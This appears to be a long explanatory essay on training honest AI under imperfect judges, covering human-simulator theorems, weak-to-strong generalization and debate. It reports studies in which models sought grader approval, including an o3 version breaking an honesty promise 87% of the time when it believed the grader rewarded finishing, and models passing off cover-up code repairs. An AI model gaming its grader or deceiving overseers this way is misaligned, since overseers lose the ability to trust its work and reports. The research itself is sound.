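The proof compares two goals. Goal H gives 1 point for the honest answer and 0 otherwise. Goal J gives 1 point for the answer that the judge believes and 0 otherwise. In training the judge is always right, so the same answers are best under both goals. A highly capable system that pursues J everywhere therefore earns perfect scores in training, and an indifferent procedure may produce it. In the situation where the judge is wrong, the system gives the answer that the judge believes and scores 0 under H.

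The argument is short because its conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption of indifference. Friedl and colleagues call a procedure indifferent between two systems if, as far as the developers know, it could produce either one. The theorem therefore rules out certainty that the system is honest, but it doesn't give the probability of a simulator. It would hold whether training produced a simulator once in a million runs or almost every time. Gradient descent finds some solutions much more easily than others. If developers understood these tendencies well enough, they might have good reason to expect an honest system, even if they could not rule out a simulator.

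A training procedure that used a model's internal activity as well as its behavior would fall outside the theorem. Harris and colleagues cite several studies in which internal activity helped predict whether a statement was true, even when the model's text was misleading. However, a pattern in that activity that matches the truth on examples people can check might represent what people believe rather than what is true.

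The reasoning about answers also applies to values. Friedl and colleagues first prove a more general result about any two goals that agree throughout training but differ elsewhere. "Repair the program" and "produce a repair that the judge will accept" are two such goals if the judge catches every cover-up in training but would miss some later.

### What predictable mistakes do

A second theorem covers judges who make mistakes in training. If a system can predict the mistakes, then every system with the best possible score is a simulator. This is much stronger than the first theorem's conclusion, which is only that a simulator might appear. The second theorem also requires that the system's answers affect nothing but its score, which simplifies the mathematics but excludes systems whose answers change what people do.

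Suppose a system has to report whether a repair is real, and it earns a point when its report matches the judge's verdict. The judge recognizes real repairs but catches only 10% of cover-ups. When the system detects a cover-up, an honest report matches the verdict 10% of the time and a false one 90% of the time. If the judge caught 60% of cover-ups, honest reports would earn more points than false ones. So with yes-or-no questions, honest reports earn the most points only if the judge is right more than half the time in every kind of case the system can recognize.

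A judge's high overall accuracy does not ensure that the system learns the intended concept. If 2% of repairs are cover-ups, a judge who catches a tenth of them is right 98.2% of the time, but the system that scores best lies about every cover-up. Errors that the system cannot predict are less harmful, because honesty still earns the highest average score if the judge is usually right.

Economists have long known how to reward people for revealing what they believe. In one kind of auction, for example, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. Friedl and colleagues point out that ELK requires more. The auctioneer has to hand over a real prize every time, whereas people want a trained system to answer honestly even when no reward depends on its answer.

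### How much a few wrong rewards matter

Real training stops well short of the best possible score, so a system might not learn to exploit every mistake. The comments on Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* include a long argument about how many it would learn to exploit. In the post, Turner considers a trainer who accidentally rewards the robot when it isn't approaching a diamond. He thinks this would slightly strengthen some unrelated habit, such as turning around near walls. In a footnote, he adds that a great many mistakes might weaken the diamond value so much that it no longer influences the system's plans, or disappears.

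One critic considered this the most serious flaw in the story. If some rewards are wrong, a part of the network that tracks how the trainers give rewards will fit all of them, while a part that tracks diamonds will fit only the correct ones. Training should therefore strengthen the first part more, and the system will end up caring about whatever earns the trainers' approval.

Turner asked what was supposed to go wrong in practice. He said that if a trainer rewards the robot 99% of the time for approaching cut gems and 90% of the time for uncut ones, the robot might come to prefer cut gems a little. The critic answered that this kind of mistake only withholds a reward the robot should have received, and that rewarding it for approaching a convincing fake is more dangerous. The robot could learn the wrong category from that second mistake without understanding the whole labeling process, because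 "real diamonds and fakes good enough to fool most people" is already a fairly natural category. Both kinds of stone end up in jewelry, for example.

Turner thought that a system trained this way would probably value both diamonds and things that look like them. He expected most rewarded episodes, such as video games in which the robot collects diamonds, to involve no fakes. He also argued that when the rewards begin, the network already has a concept of diamonds from pretraining but has never watched anyone label its behavior. Another commenter supported him by pointing out that people don't usually end up pursuing the activity of their own reward circuits, and don't know they have such circuits until they read some neuroscience.

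The disagreement was partly about how quickly errors add up. Suppose trainers give 1,000 rewards, ten of them for fakes. If each reward strengthens every concept that fits it by the same amount, "looks like a diamond" is strengthened 1,000 times and "diamond" 990 times, a difference of 1%. The critic expected a concept's influence to grow exponentially with how well it fits the rewards. If each rewarded fake doubled the odds in favor of "looks like a diamond", ten of them would multiply the odds by 1,024. The critic later said that exponential growth was not obvious and that the argument didn't depend on it, since long training on varied data could have the same result. Turner agreed that trainers might need to be quite skillful about the rewards they actually give.

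Another commenter thought the outcome would depend on whether the system forms firm values before it learns how the trainers make mistakes. If it learns about the mistakes first, it may exploit them and come to care about approval. If it already cares about diamonds and understands how training changes it, it may avoid the fakes to keep its values from drifting. The critic replied that controlling one's own training is an advanced ability that would probably come too late. The counterargument was that the system may only need to keep pursuing diamonds as before.

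The second theorem supports the critic's view of where training leads if it goes on long enough. Turner's argument is about an earlier stage, when the system is far from the best possible score, and it seems reasonable there. But the argument helps less with honesty than with diamonds, because a system that makes some fakes can still make many real diamonds, while a system that tells the truth except when it can fool its judge is honest only when people could have checked the answer themselves.

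### Testing whether a model follows its judge

A system's ordinary behavior won't reveal whether it is trying to please the judge or do what the developers want, because both usually require the same actions. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, addressed this problem by changing what a model believed about its judge, which they call a grader. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

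This is different from reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) describes a model that could write a program that passes its tests without really working. The model predicts that a grader would probably notice, so it writes a working program instead. That is what its designers wanted, but the model did it only because it expected the grader to catch the fake. Its behavior would probably change once its work became too hard to check.

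The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. For example, one set described a grader that preferred one way of writing loops and users who preferred another, and the other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then did the same tasks. If each copy adopts the preference of the grader in its own documents, the model is following the grader rather than the users. The researchers used documents because a model may recognize a preference stated in a prompt as a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 recognized the test and wrote its code the way the users wanted.

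They applied this method to several stages of the reinforcement learning that produced OpenAI's o3, using versions without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations and three choices of style, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the documents contrasted two parties other than the grader, the results changed comparatively little across versions. This suggests that the later versions had not simply become more responsive to documents in general.

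A second test involved honesty, which is more important than style. The model promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference (percentage points) |
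|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The later version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. Before it had read any of the documents, it broke the promise about as often as in the second case. An evaluation in which the model expected honesty to score well could therefore have been very misleading.

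Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, that had learned to cheat on tests. The documents shifted its behavior toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. The larger shift is a useful check on the method, because this version was already known to tend to pursue reward.

The o3 results come from a single training run, the trend was stronger on some evaluations than on others, and safety training might have changed the outcome. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The effect did not appear. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always make a model follow its grader more, though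 it seems to have done so in at least one important case.

As another sign of this tendency, Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports that versions of Claude Opus 4.8 from early in training speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their work to suit. They add that the usual remedy, training on a wider range of situations, may not remove reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward gets full marks there too, so training on those scores would not correct it.

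### When reward-seeking spreads

More varied training might encourage a system to seek reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

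Suppose a model trains on 1,000 episodes divided equally among ten environments. Training can reinforce a habit at most 100 times if it is useful in only one environment, but it can reinforce reward-seeking, or "work out what the grader wants and do it", all 1,000 times. With 100 environments, the first number drops to ten and the second stays the same. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even if it was very unlikely at the start. In this model, each tenfold reduction in its starting probability requires roughly the same percentage increase in variety for it to still dominate.

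However, "work out what the user wants and do it" is also useful in every environment, so variety should favor it over narrow habits as much as it favors reward-seeking. Which of these two strategies gains on the other depends on how easily the model can learn each and on the episodes in which the grader rewards something other than what the user wants. If the grader makes predictable mistakes in those episodes, reward-seeking scores higher. Varied training therefore seems much less worrying with an accurate grader than with a poor one, though the first theorem still applies.

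Measuring traits during training can help only if the traits show up in what the model does. When Soubki and colleagues trained a very simple simulated policy, a trait could not become more or less common if none of the available actions displayed it. While the judge is always right, a model that defers to the judge over the truth produces the same outputs as one that doesn't, so developers who track only outputs would see no change even if the network were coming to rely on the judge's opinion. Højmark's method makes the difference visible by giving the model a reason to expect that the grader and the developers disagree.

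### Telling a model how good its judge is

Harris and colleagues propose evaluation-conditioned training, a remedy that accepts imperfect judges. Each training example comes with a label describing the judge who will score it, and the model learns to match its behavior to that description. When people later use the model, the label describes a much better judge than any in the training data, in the hope that the model will behave as such a judge would want.

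One experiment tested this on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. A small language model saw one-digit addition problems with a user's answer and had to decide whether each answer was correct. It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and s points for accepting one, where s measured how easily the judge could be persuaded. In training, s varied between 0.5 and 1.5. If these values are spread evenly, accepting a wrong answer earns 1 point on average, the same as rejecting it, so without a label the judge's scores don't favor either behavior.

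As expected from the earlier arithmetic, training without labels changed almost nothing. The model accepted 47.4% of wrong answers before training and 47.9% afterward, compared with 47.6% after training with random labels. When it was trained with correct labels and given a final label describing a judge who could not be persuaded, it accepted 21.6% of wrong answers. Its accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 51.5% for the model trained without labels.

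These are averages over nine runs that differed only in their random starting conditions. Three runs failed, leaving the model about as sycophantic as before. The other six must have averaged roughly 10%, so the method worked well in those runs. A developer with a similar failure rate would need some way to recognize the failed runs, which is easy for addition but much harder for work that nobody can check.

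The labels also made the problem easier because they let the model separate the good feedback in the training data from the bad. Whenever s was below 1, the judge preferred the correct verdict, and the labels marked these cases. The model still had to extrapolate, because the final label corresponded to an s of 0, well below the lowest value in training.

A second experiment was more demanding because none of the training examples showed the desired behavior. Harris and colleagues trained a model on slanted political writing, with each piece labeled as progressive or conservative, and then asked for unbiased answers. An AI judge rated 64.8% of the answers as even-handed, compared with 49.8% when the training had no labels. The model had scored 82.0% before training on any slanted writing, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop. The model had already learned what unbiased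 writing looks like in its earlier training, so the label only had to elicit that knowledge.

Evaluation-conditioned training is therefore most promising for blind spots that developers know about and can describe. They can label a rater as easily flattered, or as having watched only one camera, but they cannot write an accurate label for a mistake that nobody has noticed. For those mistakes, they could ask for answers that would satisfy a judge who knows everything the system knows. A system that used its own beliefs to work out what such a judge would conclude would be a direct translator. But the system might instead give the answer that people would expect from a very well-informed judge, and people could not tell the difference in any case they can check.

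## Whether a stronger system can outgrow a weaker judge

To test whether a system can become better than its judge, researchers need correct answers that they keep out of the training. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI ran such a test with a small AI model as the judge and a much larger one that learned from its labels. They could then use the correct answers to see how many of the judge's mistakes the larger model had picked up.

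### OpenAI's 2023 experiment

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained a small pretrained model on correct answers to a task. They then had this weak supervisor label new examples and trained a large pretrained model, the student, on those labels, including the mistakes. To find how well the student could have done with accurate labels, they also trained the large model on correct answers. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest.

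Their main measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 12/20 = 0.6. A student that does no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers has a PGR of 1.

The researchers used three kinds of task. The first was answering two-choice questions from 22 language datasets, on subjects that included ethics and common sense. The second was finding the best first move in chess puzzles. The third was reward modeling, or predicting which of several chatbot responses people would prefer, using comparisons collected to train ChatGPT.

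| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding confidence raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% at the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
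| Reward modeling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Practice on the text of the responses, plus stopping at the ideal moment, gave about 30–40% |

The stronger student models outperformed their weaker supervisors in nearly every setting. The confidence method adds a term to the training objective to reward the student for being confident in its own answer, even when that answer differs from the supervisor's label. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Weak-to-strong generalization*, reports that GPT-4 trained this way with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the language tasks.

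The chess method, called bootstrapping, resembles the gradualist argument. A small model labels examples for a slightly larger one, which labels examples for the next, so no student is far ahead of its teacher. This clearly helped in chess, but in early tests it helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all in reward modeling.

Reward modeling is the closest of the three tasks to learning values, so its poor result is discouraging. Burns and colleagues did not know why it was harder. The improvement to 30–40% also depended partly on cheating, because they used the correct answers to choose when to stop training. Those answers were the human raters' choices, so a student with a perfect score would have learned the raters' preferences, including any mistakes. The researchers measured only how well the student predicted preferences and did not train a chatbot against the resulting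 reward model, so the experiment does not show whether the reward model would remain reliable under the heavy optimization that Gao and colleagues studied.

### Improvement as failed imitation

It is strange that students improve on their supervisors at all, because training pushes them to reproduce the supervisors' labels. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain the improvement by the student's failure to reproduce them fully. Let d be the average squared difference between the outputs of two functions. They prove that

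d(student, truth) ≤ d(teacher, truth) − d(student, teacher)

The last term is the misfit, which measures how far the trained student still is from the labels it trained on. If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20.

The proof is geometric and treats each function as a point. The functions the student could learn form a region that contains the true function. Training moves the student to the point in the region nearest the teacher. If the region is convex, meaning it has no dents, then the directions from that point to the teacher and to the true function are at least 90 degrees apart, and the inequality follows much as in Pythagoras's theorem.

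This argument assumes that the student can represent the truth exactly and finds the best possible fit to the teacher's labels. It also assumes that the student can learn any blend of two functions it can learn, which is true if training adjusts only the network's last layer, but not in general. Charikar and colleagues prove a looser version for students that can only approximate the truth and see a limited number of examples. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to classification and relax the assumption about blends.

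If the student reproduces the teacher's labels perfectly, the misfit and the gain are both zero. A small example shows why this is a problem when the judge lacks a concept. Let x measure how well a program passes visible checks, and let h measure how bad its hidden faults are. The two are unrelated, and each is scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The program's true quality is x − h. The student can measure both, and training sets the weight it gives to each.

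Suppose one judge understands hidden faults but is erratic, and labels programs x − h + e, where e is random error with variance 1, so the judge's average squared error is 1. With enough examples, the student's best fit is x − h, because nothing it can measure predicts e. Its misfit to the labels is 1, but its error is 0. A second judge has never thought of hidden faults and labels programs x. This judge's error is also 1, because h has a variance of 1. The student fits these labels perfectly by giving h a weight of zero, which leaves it with an error of 1. The student therefore becomes more accurate than the first judge but not the second, even though the two judges are equally accurate.

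### What stops a student from copying everything

In that example, the student could not represent the erratic judge's errors. A student can also improve on its teacher if training stops before the student learns the teacher's errors. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies this in simple two-layer networks. The first layer computes random features of the input and stays fixed, and training adjusts only how the second layer combines them. The student has many more features than the teacher. The paper proves that the student's error can be as small as the square of the teacher's error.

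*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) derives how the errors change during training. The student starts at zero and learns simpler components of the teacher's labels faster. After time t, it has learned a share 1 − e^(−ψt) of a component, where ψ sets how fast it learns that component. If ψ is 1 for a simple pattern and 0.01 for a complicated one, then at t = 5 the student has learned 99% of the simple pattern and only 5% of the complicated one. At t = 500, it has learned more than 99% of both.

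A narrow teacher's mistakes are mostly complicated patterns that depend on its particular random features. If training stops early, the student has learned the simple target but few of these mistakes. If training never stops, the student ends up with the same error as the teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reports a similar pattern in language models. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 percentage points to the PGR on the language tasks.

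Oliveira and Paquette also derive a limit on this improvement: the student's error cannot be smaller than the square of the teacher's, where an error of 1 means doing no better than always answering zero. A teacher with an error of 0.1 might produce a student with an error near 0.01, but a teacher with an error of 0.9 cannot produce one below 0.81. A student can therefore improve very little on a teacher that is close to guessing. The formulas rest on an approximation that matches the paper's simulations well, and they apply most directly to targets of a single degree of complexity. When a target mixes simple and complicated parts, the best time to stop training for one part may be wrong for another, and the improvement can be much smaller.

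Most explanations of this kind give the student some advantage, such as more features or training that stops early. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) shows that a student can outperform its teacher without one. The teacher and student are identical linear models, trained by the same rule until they fit their data exactly. The student can do better if the teacher labels an intermediate number of examples for it. With too few, the student learns too little of the target, and with too many, it also learns the teacher's errors. The paper cites a large study of language models in which, beyond some point, more labels from a teacher made the student worse.

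This result implies that a student doesn't need an advantage over its judge to avoid the judge's errors, and that even a large advantage is not enough. The student needs some limit that keeps out more of the judge's error than of the target. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise attributes the improvement in linear models to the student filtering out noise from the teacher's training. When the error is as simple as the target, as it is for the judge who has never thought of hidden faults, neither early stopping nor a shortage of examples will separate the two.

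### Errors that average out and errors that students copy

Suppose two judges each give the right label 70% of the time. The first makes its mistakes at random. If the student sees 25 examples that it recognizes as the same kind of case, the majority of the first judge's labels will be right about 98% of the time. The second judge is always right on 70% of cases and always wrong on the other 30%. If the student can recognize the cases in that 30%, more examples only teach it more reliably to be wrong about them.

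Burns and colleagues tested this difference by training simple linear classifiers on the internal features that a mid-sized model computed for a set of science questions. The student could use every feature, while the supervisors could use only roughly the first few hundred, depending on the run. A student trained on a supervisor's labels could therefore imitate that supervisor perfectly, and it was hardly any more accurate. The researchers then made new labels with the same accuracy by flipping correct answers at random. Students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels themselves.

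A third version used a supervisor limited to 300 features and added random errors to its labels. The student was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the random errors were added. It had removed those errors but kept the mistakes that came from the missing features.

Removing features from a supervisor is a crude way to remove its concepts, but of these experiments it comes closest to the case of a judge who lacks a concept. The result matches the theory's prediction, but the removed features were arbitrary parts of the model's activity rather than a meaningful concept such as "hidden fault". The linear student also had no initial tendency toward any answer, whereas a pretrained language model may already favor the right one.

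Burns and colleagues then went back to training whole language models, again comparing sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different places. Some sets had errors at random, some on the longest questions, and others on the questions a well-trained model was most or least sure about. The results depended heavily on where the errors were. Students quickly learned to give wrong answers to long questions, because length is easy to recognize. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

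The most extreme test added a sentence to each question stating the supervisor's opinion, so that the student could match the labels just by repeating it. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, and with the confidence method from about 0.8 to 0.05. This is worrying for systems that learn from people, because a language model may be able to predict its raters' opinions without being told them, and so become a human simulator.

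In the main experiments, the largest students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did. This offers limited reassurance, because nothing in pretraining teaches a large language model to predict a smaller one's mistakes. Burns and colleagues list this among the main ways their experiment may be easier than the real problem.

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in its framework, a student trained on biased labels does not converge on the truth, no matter how many labels are used. Mixing the labels with a second biased source generally doesn't help, because there is no reason for the two biases to cancel.

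### Choosing which labels to trust

If only some of a weak judge's labels are right, developers could try to keep just those. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, train a small network to do this. The network uses the judge's internal activity at the end of each answer to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. They train it on questions with known answers, then apply it to different questions and train the stronger system only on the highest-scoring labels.

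The table gives four of their results, as percentages of correct answers. Every student saw the same number of labels under each method.

| Task | Teacher and its score | Student | Before training | Random selection of labels | Trusted labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | OLMo2-1B, 43.1 | OLMo2-13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Competition mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B, 4.3 | Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
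| Chess | Qwen3-0.6B, 6.9 | Qwen3-14B | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess | OLMo2-1B, 28.5 | OLMo2-13B | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

On general knowledge, trusted labels were almost as good as correct ones. In the same row, the randomly selected labels recovered only 12% of the possible improvement when measured as Uzunoğlu and colleagues do, by comparing each student with its own score before training. The PGR formula compares the student with the teacher and would give 0.83, but most of that figure would reflect what the student could already do without the teacher. A high PGR can therefore be poor evidence of what the weak labels contributed.

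The chess results also bear on bootstrapping, in which each student becomes the teacher of the next larger one. The last model in the chain reached 48.2%, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from the smallest model. A chain with randomly selected labels reached only 39.1%, so small steps helped much more when something removed the errors at each step.

In the Qwen chess runs, students trained on the trusted labels often did better than students trained on the correct ones. One reason is that the method chose easier puzzles, which helped the smaller students. Another is that some of the teacher's "wrong" moves were better than the official answers, according to Stockfish, a very strong chess program. When the researchers replaced those moves with the official ones, the 14-billion-weight student did slightly worse. So a student can sometimes improve on the answer key. But showing this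 required a better judge than the answer key, and no comparable judge exists for human values.

The method needs correct answers for some related task, and it worked less well when the task's format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. Its success shows that a weak teacher's activity often contains signs that an answer is wrong, but a teacher that lacks a concept may show none. The judge who has never thought of hidden faults has no doubts about them, so the network could learn to distrust that judge's labels only if someone marked them as wrong.

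When developers can choose among several judges, Li and Cai (2026) argue in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that they should choose by the errors the student will inherit rather than by the errors the judges make. In one example, two sets of supervisors both have an average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. These numbers would fit a case in which the supervisors have an error of 4 in one direction and 1 in another, the student inherits only one of them, and the student would have an error of 2 even with perfect labels. Its total error is then 2 + 1 = 3 or 2 + 4 = 6. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) studies a related question with 12 pairs of language models on 15 tasks. It explains gains by what each model in a pair knows that the other does not, rather than by their accuracy alone.

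Li and Cai then ask whether developers could find the best supervisor without any correct answers. They construct two situations that differ only in what the correct answers are. Each supervisor gives the same labels in both situations, and each student learns the same function, so a developer could not tell the situations apart even with unlimited unlabeled data. Yet training on the first supervisor's labels increases the error from 3.25 to 4.25 in one situation and reduces it from 11.25 to 8.25 in the other.

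Comparing the supervisors with each other helps only partly, because their disagreements reveal how their errors differ but not which errors they share. If every judge lacks the same concept, they will agree about the cases where it matters. Li and Cai show that a few correct labels can settle the choice when few directions of error remain in doubt. Their results apply to students whose training is linear in the labels, which excludes ordinary fine-tuning of a language model. The results do not require the supervisors to be weak, though, and the point about shared errors seems likely to hold much more widely.

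### A concept that the judge does not have

When a judge lacks a concept, students will probably copy the resulting errors instead of averaging them out. For example, a judge who has never heard of isotopes will approve every carbon-14 diamond that looks right. These errors follow a simple rule, "approve whatever looks like a diamond", which a student can learn without modeling the judge. A student that understands isotopes can also use that concept to predict exactly when the judge will be wrong.

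Yet in the 2023 experiment, GPT-2-level supervisors must have lacked many concepts that GPT-4 had, and the students still recovered much of the performance gap on language tasks. One explanation is that small models also make many erratic mistakes, which the students could filter out. Another is that the students already tended toward the right answers. The second explanation is more hopeful because it could also apply when the supervisor lacks a concept.

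*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) describes how this could work. In one of its models, the student learns a task's easy features from the teacher and relies on its own pretraining for hard features the teacher cannot capture. In the software example, the student would already have some aversion to hidden faults from pretraining, and the judge would teach it only what counts as passing the visible checks.

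For this to work, training has to preserve what the student has already learned. Awano and Suzuki (2026) study this for reward models in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. In their theory, the true reward is a sum of parts, each depending on a different feature, and the weak teacher captures only one part. They prove that a strong model can learn this part while its features for the others stay nearly unchanged. Ordinary fine-tuning, by contrast, can damage features that resemble the one it teaches.

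The theorem is encouraging, but it requires nearly all the training examples to involve only the part that the teacher knows, and this condition fits the case of a missing concept badly. A judge who has never thought of hidden faults will score many programs that contain them, and training on those scores will push the student to ignore the faults. Even if the model keeps a feature, it may not use it to choose its behavior. For the part that the teacher does know, the guarantee is limited by the teacher's error.

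Burns and colleagues found some evidence that knowledge can survive in this way. They trained language models on weak labels, then used correct answers to fit a simple linear classifier to the models' internal activity. The classifier was 78% accurate on average, compared with 72% for the same kind of classifier on the original models and 82% for models fully trained on correct answers. Training on flawed labels had made the right answers easier to find inside the network. However, the models' own answers were noticeably worse than the classifier's, and fitting the classifier still required correct answers.

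The confidence method similarly depends on the student's existing answers. A large model's own answers to factual questions are often right. But pretraining exposes the model to many views about values, and strengthening whichever one it holds most confidently could lead it to better or worse answers than the judge's.

These experiments are also limited because they score the student against correct answers that people supplied. A small supervisor may lack a concept, but people have it and have written about it, often in text that the student read in pretraining. The experiments therefore only imitate a case in which the student has a concept that people lack. Burns and colleagues call the student's earlier exposure pretraining leakage and expect it to make their results too optimistic.

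"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also tested image models that had learned from pictures without any labels. An older classifier, AlexNet, labeled photographs to train them. AlexNet was 56.6% accurate, and its best student reached 64.2%. The same student reached 74.9% when trained on correct labels, so AlexNet's labels recovered about 42% of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and that ceiling. This shows that weak labels can bring out knowledge that a student never saw anyone put into words. However, AlexNet had learned all the categories and was just bad at recognizing them, so the experiment did not test a judge that lacks the relevant concepts.

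A closer test would withhold one meaningful concept from the judge. For example, researchers could pretrain a small model on text that never mentions security flaws, use its judgments of programs to train a student that understands security flaws, and see whether the student learns to ignore them. They could then vary how strongly the student cared about security before this training. Although people would still have the concept, the student's feedback would come from a judge that lacks it.

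### From easy cases to hard ones

Trainers could train the student only on cases that the judge gets right and hope that it generalizes to harder ones, an approach called easy-to-hard generalization. This tests the gradualist reply that shared weights can carry good behavior to cases nobody can judge. It also avoids teaching the judge's mistakes, if the judge can tell which cases are easy. A judge that lacks a concept may not be able to tell, because a carbon-14 diamond looks like an easy case.

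Burns and colleagues tested whether models trained on easy chess puzzles could solve hard ones, using difficulty ratings based on how well people do on each puzzle. They trained models on correct solutions to puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied between 800 and 1300, and tested them on puzzles rated above 2000. On these hard puzzles, the trained models did about as well as models the researchers hadn't trained on chess, or slightly worse. Training did often improve performance on puzzles somewhat harder than those in the training set, with ratings of up to 1500 or more.

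Results were better on language questions. Large models trained only on easy questions often did well, although adding harder examples to the training data generally improved accuracy. When GPT-4 ranked the questions by difficulty, early results from training on the easiest 30% or 50% looked very good. Those rankings were rough, and GPT-4 tended to rate long questions as hard even when they were easy for small models.

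In both cases, the hard questions had the same kind of correct answer as the easy ones, but difficult questions about values may not. Someone can learn from easy cases that hurting people is wrong and still have no answer to how much chimpanzees matter. The 22 language datasets included ethics, but the students' scores there measured agreement with answers people had already given. OpenAI's 2026 experiment on beneficial traits comes closer to testing values, because reward in some areas improved behavior in others, but the evaluators could judge behavior in both.

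A harder version could use questions that people can eventually settle. Trainers could reward a model only for its advice on simple dilemmas, then compare its advice on complicated ones with a group's first impressions and with the verdicts the group reaches after weeks of study and argument. If the model agreed more often with the later verdicts, it would have learned something better than its judges' immediate opinions.

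## Helping the judge keep up

People who study a dilemma for weeks can usually judge advice about it better than they could on the first day. Training needs too many scores for anyone to spend weeks on each one, but there may be faster ways to improve a judge. If the judge's abilities grew as quickly as the system's concepts, the judge could always tell good behavior from bad, and the correction that the gradualist argument relies on would continue.

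Most proposals for helping the judge rely on other AI systems, or on more copies of the system in training. Each still leaves the judge something to decide alone, and the method is only as reliable as that decision.

### Breaking a question into parts

In decomposition, a person or an AI system splits a question that the judge cannot answer into smaller questions, and keeps splitting them until the judge can answer every one. Suppose a rater who has never heard of isotopes has to decide whether a diamond is safe to wear. An assistant could ask whether the stone gives off radiation, how much of it would reach the wearer, and whether that amount makes people ill. The rater can answer these questions from instruments and medical records, without the concept of carbon-14.

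The rater still has to answer the smallest questions correctly and then decide whether the answers together settle the original question, a step that is easy to overlook. If the assistant never asks about the jeweler who cuts the stone and breathes the dust, every answer can be right and the stone can still hurt someone. Similarly, every function in a program may match its description, and the program may still fail because two functions write dates in different formats.

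Large questions are also a problem because the judge's errors accumulate. If fully checking a program requires answering 1,000 small questions, and the judge answers each correctly 99.9% of the time, all the answers will be right only 37% of the time.

New concepts tend to make the list of questions longer. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument can be short in a form that an AI system can check, but too long for the system to write out in a form that a person can check. Better concepts would have this effect because a good concept replaces a long description with a short one, and translating the argument back into the judge's concepts brings the long description back.

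Some knowledge may not split into steps. A doctor who has seen thousands of patients can often tell that someone is seriously ill before being able to say why. A system that has learned from an enormous number of documents probably has a lot of knowledge like this. A judge could compare the system's past hunches with what happened, but only in cases where the outcome eventually became known.

### Criticism from another AI system

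Confirming a flaw is usually easier than finding it, so developers can use one AI system to criticize another's work. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an AI reviewer examines a large change to a program and claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The system that wrote the code defends it by tracing the function step by step. The reviewer disputes a single step, which uses a software library. The coding system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. Now the judge only has to check which version is installed, without understanding the rest of the program.

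Help like this could improve training a great deal. In the earlier software example, training with a judge who caught one hidden fault in ten produced a system that made real repairs 47% of the time. Suppose a critic reports 80% of the faults this judge misses, and the judge confirms 90% of those reports. The judge then catches about 75% of hidden faults. Suppose also that false criticisms lead the judge to reject 6% of real repairs. Real repairs then score 0.94 on average, cover-ups 0.25, and programs that still crash 0. With the same penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the final share of real repairs rises from 47% to 89%.

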